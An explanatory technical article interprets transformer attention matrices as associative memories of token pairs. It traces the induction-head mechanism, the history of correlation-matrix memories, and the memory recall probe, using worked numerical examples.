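# Attention Weight Matrices as Associative Memories of Token Pairs

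## Attention layers, embeddings and the repeated-pair task

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes a sequence of text fragments and, in its usual form today, predicts the next one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and it now underlies most language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer stores what it has learned in its weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers adjusted during training. One proposal is to interpret these matrices, chiefly those inside attention layers, as associative memories. Each matrix would then store pairs of vectors and return one member of a pair when it receives the other. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) developed this interpretation for a small behaviour that seems to be ubiquitous in transformer language models,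 which is to continue "a b … a" with "b". Later work has applied it to other tasks. *Assign and Add* (2026), for instance, uses it to study a two-layer transformer that adds numbers held in variables.

### From token to vector and back

A language model works on tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The vocabulary is fixed in advance: 65 characters in the experiments of Bietti and colleagues, about 50,000 tokens in the models of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token a has an embedding w_E(a), a vector of d numbers that represents it inside the model. Token embeddings carry no word order, so the original design also gives each position t a positional embedding pₜ and adds the two. If zₜ is the token at position t, the vector that enters the first layer there is

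xₜ = w_E(zₜ) + pₜ

Vaswani and colleagues built the pₜ from sine and cosine waves and got nearly identical results with learned vectors. Many newer models introduce position during the attention computation instead, but the additive version is easier to follow, and Bietti and colleagues use it.

Each layer computes an update for every position and adds it to the vector already there. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. After several layers the vector at one position is

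token embedding + positional embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

A matrix that takes its input from the stream therefore almost always receives a sum of several vectors rather than a single embedding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, gives the same decomposition. Like most such analyses, it leaves out a normalisation step, which for any one input does little more than rescale the vector.

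To make a prediction, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with the output embedding w_U(k) of each token k in the vocabulary. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For u = (1, 2) and v = (4, 1), it is 1·4 + 2·1 = 6. For u and w = (2, −1), it is 0, which means that u and w are orthogonal. The unembedding matrix W_U has the output embeddings as its rows, so multiplying it by the final vector gives one score per token.

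Softmax then turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the scores by five raises the largest probability above 0.99, so the probabilities depend on the size of the scores as well as their order.

Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers between embedding and unembedding can at best approximate the global bigrams. These are the probabilities that one token follows another across the whole training data, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Predictions that depend on text before the current token require moving information between positions, which only attention layers do. The feed-forward layers that alternate with them process each position separately.

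### What one attention head computes

An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side and add their outputs to the stream. Each head has a query matrix W_Q, a key matrix W_K, a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O. For position t, the head assigns a weight to every position s up to and including t:

A(t, s) = softmax over s ≤ t of (W_Q xₜ) · (W_K xₛ) / √d_head

Here d_head is the length of the query and key vectors, and the restriction to s ≤ t keeps the tokens still to come out of the calculation. The head then adds this to the residual stream at position t:

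output(t) = sum over s ≤ t of A(t, s) · W_O W_V xₛ

The four matrices enter only as two products. The first is the QK matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, where the raised T swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The attention score between two positions is xₜᵀ W_QK xₛ divided by √d_head, so the QK matrix determines where the head reads from. The second is the OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, which determines what an attended position contributes. The two roles are separate. Elhage and colleagues observe that if one records the attention weights in one run and holds them fixed in a second, the output scores of a model built only from attention layers become a linear function of its input tokens.

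The separation has a drawback, which Elhage and colleagues found in the weights of one-layer models. Suppose a head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and so helps to predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Attending to "keep" raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay", whichever word the head attends from, so the head must also make the incorrect phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

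A head's two matrices usually have low rank, so they respond to few independent directions. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, the stream has 512 dimensions and each of the eight heads works with 64. Each head's QK matrix is 512 by 512, but its rank is at most 64 because everything passes through 64 numbers. Elhage and colleagues report that a typical head works with between a tenth and a hundredth as many dimensions as the stream. Bietti and colleagues mostly study a simpler case, with one head per layer and full-sized matrices, which matters when applying their results to real models. Barez and colleagues mention two current architectures that also reduce keys and values. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, where several heads share them, and DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses them.

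The simplest low-rank matrix has rank one and is an outer product, v uᵀ, whose entries are the products of each entry of v with each entry of u. If u = (1, 2) and v = (4, 1), its rows are (4, 8) and (1, 2). Multiplying this matrix by u gives (20, 5), which is five times v. Multiplying it by w = (2, −1), which is orthogonal to u, gives (0, 0). In general, v uᵀ maps any input x to v multiplied by the number u · x, so it maps u to a multiple of v and any vector orthogonal to u to zero. A sum of outer products can therefore serve as a memory for many pairs, provided that their input vectors are nearly orthogonal.

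### Why random vectors hardly overlap

At most d vectors in d dimensions can be mutually orthogonal, so 50,000 tokens cannot all have orthogonal embeddings in a 768-dimensional residual stream. Many more vectors can be nearly orthogonal, meaning their dot products are close to zero, and random vectors in high dimensions usually are.

Take two vectors u and v whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The squared length of u is a sum of d terms that average 1/d each, so it is close to 1. The dot product u · v is also a sum of d terms, but each is a product of two independent numbers, with mean 0 and variance 1/d². The variances add up to d · 1/d² = 1/d, so the dot product typically has size 1/√d. This is about 0.09 in the 128 dimensions that Bietti and colleagues use in most of their experiments, and 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. The dot product is small because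 its positive and negative terms mostly cancel, which can't happen in the squared length, where every term is positive.

The factor √d_head in the attention formula comes from the same arithmetic. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the entries of a query and a key have variance 1 instead of 1/d, their dot product has variance d_head. With 64 dimensions, typical scores have size 8, which is large enough to push softmax towards all-or-nothing weights, where training gradients become tiny. Dividing by √64 brings the typical size back to 1.

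Multiplying a vector x by a random matrix W also gives a vector nearly orthogonal to x. Bietti and colleagues show that if W has independent random entries of variance 1/d, then Wx is about as long as x, but the dot product of the two is only of order 1/√d. Wx is a remapped embedding, a second vector for the same token that a later matrix can distinguish from the first. These results are for random vectors, and trained embeddings may not behave the same way. In wide models, Elhage and colleagues found token embeddings concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions.

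### Continuing a repeated pair

In the induction task, a sequence contains the token a followed by b, then other material, then a again, and the model should predict b. For example, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" several times in the opening of the first Harry Potter book, so a model that does induction predicts "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) noticed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that this prediction is too strong at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", and that predictions for "Potter" got worse at the stage of training when the ability to do induction appeared.

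A bigram table cannot solve the task because the rule must hold for any a and b, including pairs that were never adjacent in the training data. The usual solution uses two attention heads in different layers. For example, a might appear at position 5, b at position 6, and a again at position 20.

The previous-token head in the first layer uses positional embeddings to attend from each position to the one just before it, regardless of the tokens. At position 6 it therefore reads from position 5, and its OV matrix adds a remapped embedding of a to the residual stream. Position 6 now holds b's embedding, the positional embedding for position 6, and the remapped embedding of a, which marks a as the previous token. Without the remapping, position 6 would be hard to distinguish from a position where the token is a.

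At position 20, the induction head, which is in a later layer, forms its query from the current token, a, and its keys from the marks that the previous-token head has left along the sequence. The mark at position 6 matches the query, so softmax puts most of the weight there. The OV matrix converts b's embedding into b's output embedding, which raises b's score.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves by construction that a two-layer circuit of this type counts exact matches when its attention weights are large, and that it also uses evidence from shorter or partial matches when the weights are smaller, much as classical language models did to handle rare phrases.

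One ordinary attention layer is not enough. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that b and the second a initially share no information. The attention score between positions 20 and 6 can depend on the two tokens and their positions, but the representation at position 6 does not yet contain information about what came before it.

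Bietti and colleagues compared one-layer and two-layer transformers on synthetic text. They sampled sequences from the character bigrams of Shakespeare, but chose a few trigger tokens and gave each a successor that always followed it within a sequence and changed between sequences. From a trigger's second occurrence on, the two-layer model predicted the successor with over 99 per cent accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95 per cent when they varied. The one-layer model reached around 55 per cent.

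Olsson and colleagues tested the same point by changing the architecture so that each key became an adjustable blend of the current token's key and the previous token's. With this change, one-layer models gained the strong use of context that they otherwise never develop. This is good evidence that one-layer models normally fall short because they lack the shifted key, not because they lack depth as such.

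Olsson and colleagues report signs of another route in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that doesn't use a previous-token head. The earlier head attends from the second a to the first and copies its positional embedding. The later head shifts that position forward by one and reads from the token there. This works only if the residual stream contains positional embeddings.

### Discovery, and what the heads account for

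Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in December 2021 and credit the discovery to their co-author Chris Olah. They found the heads by analyzing a small model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. They then tested their explanation on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help, and the heads still attended to the right places. A later correction to one of their diagrams showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even in this small model the mechanism was somewhat more complicated than the two-step explanation.

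In March 2022 Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random sequences, attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current token and raises that token's score. In every model with more than one layer, such heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. During the same period the models became much better at in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. The study measured this by how much lower the prediction error was at the 500th token than at the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of information).

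"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" suggests that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too. The evidence is strong for small attention-only models, where removing the heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was only correlational.

Later work supports a more modest claim, that induction heads seem to be a real and widespread part of how transformers use context, though probably not most of it in large models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) finds heads with high induction scores in all eight small open models it examines, from 0.869 to 0.978 where chance would give about 0.011. In the smallest model, however, removing the top induction head impaired in-context copying less than removing the feed-forward block in the same layer. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues,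 2026), removing induction heads impaired language models' ability to recall a list in order more than removing randomly chosen heads did. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that learning a task from a few examples suffers more from the loss of function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate, than from the loss of induction heads.

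The repeated-pair task is a good test case for reading weights because the behaviour is exact and the model needs few parts. Muşat and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on a version of the task with 32 tokens and 32 positions, then expressed its matrix products in terms of the embeddings. Apart from some noise, each product was a single diagonal line of large entries. What must the QK and OV matrices contain for the model to output b after a, even when the two never appeared together in training?

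## How a matrix stores pairs of vectors

In the repeated-pair task, the induction head's OV matrix has to convert the embedding of every token b in the vocabulary into b's output embedding. The QK matrices have to do something similar with other lists of pairs. Bietti and colleagues propose that each matrix stores its list as a weighted sum of outer products.

### The definition, and what recall returns

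Take input vectors u₁, u₂, … and output vectors v₁, v₂, …. An associative memory for them is the matrix

W = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ uᵢᵀ

where the coefficient αᵢⱼ sets how strongly W pairs the input uᵢ with the output vⱼ. If each input has a single partner, most of the coefficients are zero. If the remaining ones are all equal, W is a Hebbian sum, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together.

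Recall starts by multiplying W by an input uᵢ, which gives a vector. The dot product of that vector with a candidate output vⱼ is the candidate's score, vⱼᵀWuᵢ. Substituting the definition of W gives

vⱼᵀ W uᵢ = Σₖₗ αₖₗ (vⱼ · vₗ)(uₖ · uᵢ)

So every stored pair contributes to every score, in proportion to its coefficient and to two overlaps, one between outputs and one between inputs. If the inputs are orthonormal (mutually orthogonal and of length 1) and the outputs are too, the product of overlaps is 1 for the term with k = i and l = j and 0 for all the others, so the score is exactly αᵢⱼ.

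With near-orthogonal vectors, the score is αᵢⱼ plus interference. To estimate the interference roughly, let W be the Hebbian sum, with all weights equal to 1, of n pairs of random vectors in d dimensions, where uᵢ is paired with vᵢ. The correct partner of uᵢ scores about 1. The score of a wrong candidate vⱼ includes vⱼ · vᵢ from the pair that contains uᵢ and uⱼ · uᵢ from the pair that contains vⱼ, each typically about 1/√d in size. Every other pair adds a product of two small overlaps, of size about 1/d. These products have random signs and partly cancel, so their total grows only as √n/d. With 65 pairs in 128 dimensions, a wrong candidate typically scores about 0.14 above or below zero.

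The vector Wuᵢ may be some distance from vᵢ, since it also contains a little of every other output. This is less of a problem in a transformer because, as Bietti and colleagues point out, transformers often use such vectors only through their dot products with other vectors, as in attention scores and output scores. The ranking of the scores and the gaps between them are then what matter. The usual criterion is top-1 retrieval, which requires the correct partner to score above every competitor. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the older requirement that the output equal the stored vector, and calculate how many random pairs a matrix can hold under top-1 retrieval.

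### An example in two dimensions

Let u₁ = (1, 0) and v₁ = (1, 0), and let u₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0, 1). All four vectors have length 1, but the inputs overlap, with u₁ · u₂ = 0.6. The Hebbian sum with unit weights, v₁u₁ᵀ + v₂u₂ᵀ, is the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). It maps u₁ to (1, 0.6), so v₁ scores 1 and v₂ scores 0.6. It maps u₂ to (0.6, 1), so v₁ scores 0.6 and v₂ scores 1. The matrix recalls both pairs, but the overlap reduces the margin from 1 to 0.4.

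Now add a third pair, u₃ = (0.8, 0.6) and v₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The matrix becomes the one with rows (1.48, 0.36) and (1.24, 1.28). Splitting the scores for u₁ by the pair that contributes them gives:

| Candidate | From pair 1 | From pair 2 | From pair 3 | Score for u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1.00 | 0 | 0.48 | 1.48 |
| v₂ | 0 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 1.24 |
| v₃ | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.88 |

The wrong candidate, v₃, scores highest for u₁. It overlaps with both other outputs, so their pairs raise its score, and its own pair also contributes because u₃ is close to u₁. v₃ also scores highest for u₂, with 2.12 against 1.77, and only u₃ still retrieves its partner.

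It is tempting to conclude that three pairs are too many for a two-by-two matrix, but that is wrong. The matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) retrieves all three. It maps u₁ to (1, 0) and u₂ to (0, 1), which are v₁ and v₂ exactly. It maps u₃ to (0.35, 0.75), for which v₃ scores 0.81, v₂ scores 0.75 and v₁ scores 0.35. As a sum of outer products, this matrix is

1.5625 (v₁u₁ᵀ + v₂u₂ᵀ) − 0.9375 (v₂u₁ᵀ + v₁u₂ᵀ)

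The negative weights on the mismatched pairs cancel the effect of the overlap between u₁ and u₂. The earlier sum failed because its weights were equal. The new sum has no term for the third pair, and the matrix retrieves v₃ from u₃ only because u₃ lies between the other two inputs and v₃ between the other two outputs.

### From switches to correlation matrices

The idea of storing associations in a grid of connections is older than the mathematics above. In 1961 the German computer scientist Karl Steinbuch published the Lernmatrix ("learning matrix"). One set of lines stood for features of an input, such as a letter of the alphabet, and the lines crossing them stood for meanings. Training strengthened the connections between lines that were active together. In the obituary *1917 Karl Steinbuch 2005*, Widrow, Hartenstein and Hecht-Nielsen (2005) recall that the work was slow to become known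 because Steinbuch published it in German. An English account followed in 1963.

In Britain, the same kind of grid came out of an interest in holograms. A hologram spreads the record of an image over a whole plate, which made it an attractive model of human memory. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969) argued in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* that other devices could improve on the features that made holograms attractive. Willshaw (1971) analysed one of these devices, the Associative Net, in a doctoral thesis, *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*. The net's input lines cross its output lines, with a switch at every crossing. To store a pair, the net receives pulses on some of its input lines and some of its output lines, and each switch where two pulses meet turns on. Once on, a switch stays on, however many later pairs use it.

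To recall the output of a stored pair, one sends pulses down the pair's input lines again. Each "on" switch they meet passes a pulse to its output line, and an output line fires if it collects as many pulses as there are active inputs. The correct lines always reach this threshold. A wrong line reaches it only if other pairs have turned on every switch connecting it to the active inputs, which is how interference arises in a binary memory. Willshaw calculated that a large net stores information most densely when about half of its switches are on.

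Willshaw also considered faulty inputs. The net could be set up to tolerate both missing and superfluous pulses, though it then stored less, and superfluous pulses did more harm. A net with a million input lines and a million output lines reached 17 per cent of the theoretical maximum density when it was designed for inputs in which half of the correct pulses were missing and a tenth of the pulses present were wrong. It reached 11 per cent when a tenth of the correct pulses were missing and half of the pulses present were wrong.

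Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, replaced the switches with graded quantities. To store a key vector q together with a data vector x, one adds to each element of the matrix the product of the corresponding entries of q and x. After several pairs, the matrix is c Σₚ xₚqₚᵀ, where c is a constant, which is the Hebbian sum. Multiplying it by one of the keys, qᵣ, gives

c |qᵣ|² xᵣ + c Σₚ≠ᵣ (qₚ · qᵣ) xₚ

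The first term has the same direction as the wanted vector, though its length may differ. Kohonen called the second term crosstalk, and it is zero if the keys are orthogonal. The memory also worked with most of the matrix elements missing. In one simulation, it stored patterns on a grid of 140 points using 4,000 randomly placed elements instead of the full 19,600, and still reconstructed most of a stored pattern from a key that resembled it.

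Anderson (1972) reached the same rule in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, using a model in which one group of neurons projects to another. Each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. If u lists the activities of the first group and v those of the second, the change in the connection matrix is a multiple of v uᵀ.

Kohonen (1973) showed that exact recall needs only linearly independent keys, rather than orthogonal ones, if the matrix is fitted by least squares instead of by adding up outer products. Keys are linearly independent when none of them is a linear combination of the others, which is a mild condition as long as there are no more pairs than dimensions. In the two-dimensional example, the second matrix is the least-squares solution for the first two pairs.

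All of these matrices except the Associative Net are linear in their input, but the neural modellers did not consider linearity essential. In *Storage and Processing of Information in Distributed Associative Memory Systems*, Kohonen, Lehtiö and Oja (1981) described it as a first approximation and noted that one could add a threshold or another nonlinear step at the output. Attention has such a step, because it applies softmax to the scores from the QK matrix.

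### Recalling a partner or completing a pattern

A memory is hetero-associative if the input and the item it retrieves are different, as when a key retrieves a separate data vector, and auto-associative if they are the same. The matrix of an auto-associative memory is Σₚ xₚxₚᵀ, and it is useful for recovering a whole pattern from part of it or from a damaged copy. *Information Processing Using a Model of Associative Memory* (Nakano and Nagumo, 1971) describes a memory of this kind, the Associatron. Nakano and Nagumo simulated a version with 180 neurons, applied it to simple concept formation and game playing, and built a trial version with 25 neurons in hardware. Kohonen's simulation with 140 points was also auto-associative, as is the Hopfield network of 1982, the best-known associative memory.

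Auto-associative and hetero-associative memories are constructed in the same way, but an auto-associative memory has to accept almost any fragment of a pattern as its input, while a hetero-associative one expects a particular input for each output. An auto-associative net is also symmetrical, so half of its switches are redundant. Willshaw found that having to accept almost any fragment halves the storage efficiency of a large Associative Net, even when the redundant switches are not counted.

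The matrices that matter for induction are hetero-associative, even when both vectors in a pair represent the same token. For example, the induction head has to match the embedding of token *a* with its remapped embedding. These two vectors are nearly orthogonal, so a memory that only completes patterns could not connect them.

### Reading a trained matrix in token coordinates

The entries of a trained weight matrix mean little by themselves, because the individual dimensions of the residual stream usually have no obvious meaning. To see which pairs a matrix connects, one multiplies it on both sides by the vectors it might pair. For an OV matrix, these are token embeddings and output embeddings:

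w_U(k)ᵀ W_OV w_E(a)

This is how much full attention to token a raises the score of token k, ignoring later layers and normalisation. If W_E is the matrix whose columns are the token embeddings, the product W_U W_OV W_E contains this number for every pair of tokens a and k. For a head that copies the token it attends to, the large entries of this product should be on the diagonal, where k = a.

For a QK matrix both sides are inputs to attention, so the simplest version uses token embeddings twice:

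w_E(a)ᵀ W_QK w_E(b)

Entry (a, b) of the matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E is the part of the attention score, before division by √d_head, that comes from token a at the attending position and token b at the attended position.

Token embeddings are the right choice only if they carry the information the head uses. A previous-token head matches positions, so its table should use position embeddings, pₜᵀ W_QK pₛ, and the large entries should lie one step off the diagonal, at s = t − 1. For an induction head, the attended side needs token embeddings remapped by the previous-token head's OV matrix. A table with plain token embeddings on both sides could look like noise even if the head worked perfectly. Bietti and colleagues plotted such tables for three trained matrices in a simplified two-layer model. For each matrix, they used the two sets of vectors that it should connect if the induction circuit is present.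 They fixed the query matrices to the identity, so each key matrix served as the whole QK matrix.

In an ordinary transformer, one should apply the method to the products W_QK and W_OV rather than to their factors, because the factors are not unique. For any invertible matrix R of the right size, replacing W_O with W_O R and W_V with R⁻¹W_V changes both factors but not the head's behaviour. The product can still store the pairs when the factors have low rank. Bietti and colleagues give a construction in which each factor is a random matrix plus a sum of outer products. Multiplying the two factors gives four terms, two of which reproduce the desired pairs, while the other two nearly vanish if the head has enough dimensions.

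Adding the same number to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output. An entry in a QK table therefore matters only relative to other entries for the same attending token, and an entry in an OV table matters only relative to the entries for other output tokens with the same attended token. This means a column of uniformly large numbers may have no effect.

The entries are also scores, and they equal the coefficients αᵢⱼ only when the embeddings are orthonormal. In the second two-dimensional matrix, the score of v₁ for u₁ is 1 although the pair's coefficient is 1.5625, and the score of v₂ is 0 although its coefficient is −0.9375. For trained embeddings with many similar tokens, the table may therefore contain large entries for pairs that have no outer product of their own. If "cat" and "dog" have similar embeddings, a matrix that stores a pair containing "cat" will give much of that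 pair's score to the same pair with "dog" in place of "cat".

For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 768 dimensions and heads of size 64, each table has 2.5 billion entries, all computed from the embeddings and fewer than 100,000 numbers in the head. The entries can't vary independently, so a search for striking examples will probably find some in any head.

### When the description has no content

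One objection to the whole interpretation is that every matrix is a weighted sum of the outer products vⱼuᵢᵀ if the vectors uᵢ span the input space and the vectors vⱼ span the output space. This is because any matrix is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the outer product of two coordinate vectors. Each coordinate vector is a combination of the uᵢ or of the vⱼ, and multiplying out these combinations gives the weights αᵢⱼ.

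Embeddings of 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions ordinarily span the space, so any matrix of the right size, trained or random, can be written as a weighted sum of their outer products. The sum has far more coefficients than the matrix has entries, so infinitely many choices of coefficients give the same matrix. The objection is that describing a weight matrix as such a sum therefore doesn't distinguish it from any other matrix of the same size.

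Requiring a small number of outer products does not help either, because the singular value decomposition expresses any d-by-d matrix as a sum of at most d outer products of exactly orthonormal vectors. But those vectors come from the matrix itself and need not correspond to any token or position.

In the experiments of Bietti and colleagues, the objection is weaker for matrices that pair tokens than for the matrix that pairs positions. The 65 token embeddings cannot span 128 dimensions, so most matrices cannot be written as a sum of outer products of token embeddings. Such a sum has at most 65² = 4,225 free coefficients, while an arbitrary matrix has 16,384 entries. The 256 random positional embeddings, one for each position in a sequence, span the space, so the objection applies in full to the matrix that pairs positions.

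The interpretation is testable only when it restricts the coefficients. They must match pairs named before anyone examines the matrix, and they must be either few or predictable from something other than the matrix. For the previous-token head, the prediction is that each position after the first is paired with the one before it. These are 255 of the 65,536 possible pairs of positions, and a trained matrix could easily fail to have them.

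Coefficients can be predictable without being few. Bietti and colleagues propose that a linear feed-forward layer could store the global bigrams as

W_F = Σᵢⱼ log π(j | i) w_U(j) w_E(i)ᵀ

where π(j | i) is the global bigram probability of token j after token i. With near-orthonormal embeddings, token j then scores about log π(j | i) after token i, and softmax turns these scores back into the probabilities. All of the possible pairs may appear in this sum, but one can work out every coefficient by counting characters in Shakespeare, without access to the model.

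A sum of outer products expresses a hypothesis about which pairs of vectors a matrix stores. The evidence has to come from testing a particular list of pairs. A good list follows from an account of how the model could solve its task, and the test is much weaker if researchers choose the pairs after seeing which entries of the table are large.

### The recall probe

Bietti and colleagues use a simple test of this kind, which they call a memory recall probe. It starts from a set M of intended pairs (i, j). For each pair, one multiplies the trained matrix W by uᵢ, computes the score of every candidate output, and checks whether vⱼ has the highest. The result is the fraction of pairs that pass:

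R = (1/|M|) Σ over (i, j) in M of 1{j = argmaxⱼ′ vⱼ′ᵀ W uᵢ}

Here |M| is the number of pairs, the argmax is the candidate with the highest score, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The probe measures top-1 retrieval on a list fixed in advance. In the two-dimensional example, the Hebbian sum of three pairs scores 1/3 and the matrix with negative weights scores 1. A random matrix tested on a vocabulary of 65 tokens would average about 1/65, so a score near 1 is strong evidence that the pairs don't just result from how the matrix is written.

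The probe does not suit the global bigrams, where each token has many possible successors, so Bietti and colleagues compare whole distributions instead. They apply softmax to the scores that W_F alone produces for each token and measure the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true bigram probabilities. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree.

The probe records only which candidate scores highest, not by how much. Dividing a QK matrix by 1,000, for example, does not change its recall but may make the attention weights almost uniform. The probe also tests one clean vector at a time, whereas in the running model the matrix receives a sum of several. Finally, the probe does not detect additional pairs stored in the matrix. In a theoretical analysis of the first step of training, Bietti and colleagues found that the induction head's output matrix acquires both the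 intended pairs and a spurious set that comes from the first layer's output. A probe for the intended pairs would give a perfect score with or without the spurious set.

A matrix can get a perfect score even if training did not store each pair separately, as the third pair in the two-dimensional example shows. When embeddings are similar, a matrix may retrieve a pair because it has stored the neighbouring ones. The model gets the right answer either way, but the difference matters when counting the pairs a matrix has stored or removing a single one.

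The choice of M also affects the result. If the trigger tokens are the same in every sequence, the induction head has to recognise only those tokens, so a low score on the full vocabulary would not mean that it had failed to learn its task. Bietti and colleagues therefore test the head's key matrix on the triggers alone in that case, and note that this test is easier than the one for random triggers, which covers the whole vocabulary.

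Most importantly, the probe cannot show that the model uses a stored pair. In the same analysis of the first training step, the output matrix already maps each token to its correct output embedding, yet the model's predictions are still close to random. Attention is still spread evenly over the sequence, so the matrix receives an average of all the tokens and cannot single out the right one. In models with more heads and layers, several matrices may store the same association, and different training runs may put it in different places. Bietti and colleagues conclude that finding the responsible matrix in such models usually requires causal methods, which intervene on parts of the running model and measure how its output changes.

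## Induction as three stores used in sequence

The recall probe needs a list of intended pairs. For the repeated-pair task, Bietti and colleagues take their lists from a construction, a two-layer transformer with hand-picked weights that continues "a b … a" with "b". Only three of its matrices store pairs. Two determine where the previous-token head and the induction head attend, and the third turns the token that the induction head attends to into a prediction.

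### The three matrices

The construction sets

W_K¹ = Σₜ pₜ pₜ₋₁ᵀ, with t running from 2 to T

W_K² = Σₖ w_E(k) (W_O¹ W_V¹ w_E(k))ᵀ, with k running over the possible trigger tokens

W_O² = Σₖ w_U(k) (W_V² w_E(k))ᵀ, with k running over the whole vocabulary

The superscripts 1 and 2 are layer indices, not powers. T is the sequence length, pₜ is the positional embedding of position t, and w_E(k) and w_U(k) are the embedding and output embedding of token k. The query matrices are the identity, so the attention score of position t for position s is xₜᵀ W_K xₛ, with the attending position on the left. The construction omits the division by √d_head, which would only rescale the scores.

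W_K¹, the position store, belongs to the previous-token head. It pairs each position with the one before it, so pₜᵀ W_K¹ pₛ is about 1 when s = t − 1 and about 0 otherwise. The vectors xₜ and xₛ also contain token embeddings, but these are nearly orthogonal to the position embeddings stored in W_K¹, so they hardly affect the score.

The matching store is W_K² in the induction head. The previous-token head's OV matrix, W_O¹ W_V¹, maps token k's embedding w_E(k) to a remapped embedding, which Bietti and colleagues write as w₁(k). The matching store pairs each token's embedding with its remapped embedding, so a position whose token is a has a score of about 1 with any position that carries w₁(a).

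W_O² is the output store. The induction head's random value matrix, W_V², remaps whatever the head attends to, and W_O² pairs each remapped token with that token's output embedding. If the head attends to a position whose token is b, it therefore adds w_U(b) to the residual stream.

The remaining matrices, W_O¹, W_V¹ and W_V², keep their random initial values and store nothing. One can check by hand that the three sums implement induction, and Bietti and colleagues also show that gradient descent can produce them.

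### Tracing "a b c a"

Our example is the context "a b c a" with a start token in front, as in many language models. The start token has position 0, the other four tokens have positions 1 to 4, and the position store gets one extra pair, p₁p₀ᵀ. We assume for now that all vectors are exactly orthonormal and that softmax gives all the weight to the highest score, or equal weights if all scores are the same. The start token has no output embedding because the model never predicts it.

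The previous-token head copies everything at the position it attends to, including the positional embedding. In the table, p′ₜ is the remapped positional embedding W_O¹ W_V¹ pₜ. No later matrix uses it.

| Position | Token | Enters layer 1 | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | w_E(start) + p₀ | w₁(start) + p′₀ | nothing |
| 1 | a | w_E(a) + p₁ | w₁(start) + p′₀ | ½ w_U(a) |
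| 2 | b | w_E(b) + p₂ | w₁(a) + p′₁ | ⅓ w_U(a) + ⅓ w_U(b) |
| 3 | c | w_E(c) + p₃ | w₁(b) + p′₂ | ¼ w_U(a) + ¼ w_U(b) + ¼ w_U(c) |
| 4 | a | w_E(a) + p₄ | w₁(c) + p′₃ | w_U(b) |

After layer 1, the residual stream at position 2 is

w_E(b) + p₂ + w₁(a) + p′₁

This sum represents both "the token here is b" and "the token before was a". At position 4 it is

w_E(a) + p₄ + w₁(c) + p′₃

The induction head at position 4 computes the score x₄ᵀ W_K² xₛ for every position s. The left-hand vectors in the matching store are all token embeddings, and the only token embedding in x₄ is w_E(a). Only the term w_E(a) w₁(a)ᵀ therefore contributes, so the score is w₁(a) · xₛ. It is 1 at position 2, where xₛ contains w₁(a), and 0 everywhere else.

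The head therefore reads from position 2. W_V² remaps all four of the vectors there, but the output store responds only to the remapped w_E(b) and returns w_U(b). The final vector at position 4 is

w_E(a) + p₄ + w₁(c) + p′₃ + w_U(b)

Its dot product is 1 with w_U(b) and 0 with every other output embedding, so the model predicts b. If the vectors were random in 128 dimensions instead of exactly orthonormal, the four leftover vectors would typically shift each token's score up or down by about 0.18.

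At positions 1 to 3, the current token has not occurred before, so no position carries a matching mark. All the attention scores are 0, and the head averages over everything up to that point. This slightly raises the output score of every token seen so far. The construction cannot switch the head off when there is no match.

The start token matters because attention weights must sum to 1. Without it, position 1 could attend only to itself, so it would carry w₁(a) even though nothing precedes it. The last a would then match positions 1 and 2 equally well, and the model would give a and b the same score.

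### How sharp the attention has to be

A score of 1 does not stand out much from scores of 0. At position 3, the previous-token head chooses among four positions, one with a score of 1 and three with a score of 0. The correct position gets only

e / (e + 3) ≈ 0.48

of the attention. Bietti and colleagues point out that rescaling the key matrices makes attention more peaked. If the position store is multiplied by 5, the share becomes e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3) ≈ 0.98.

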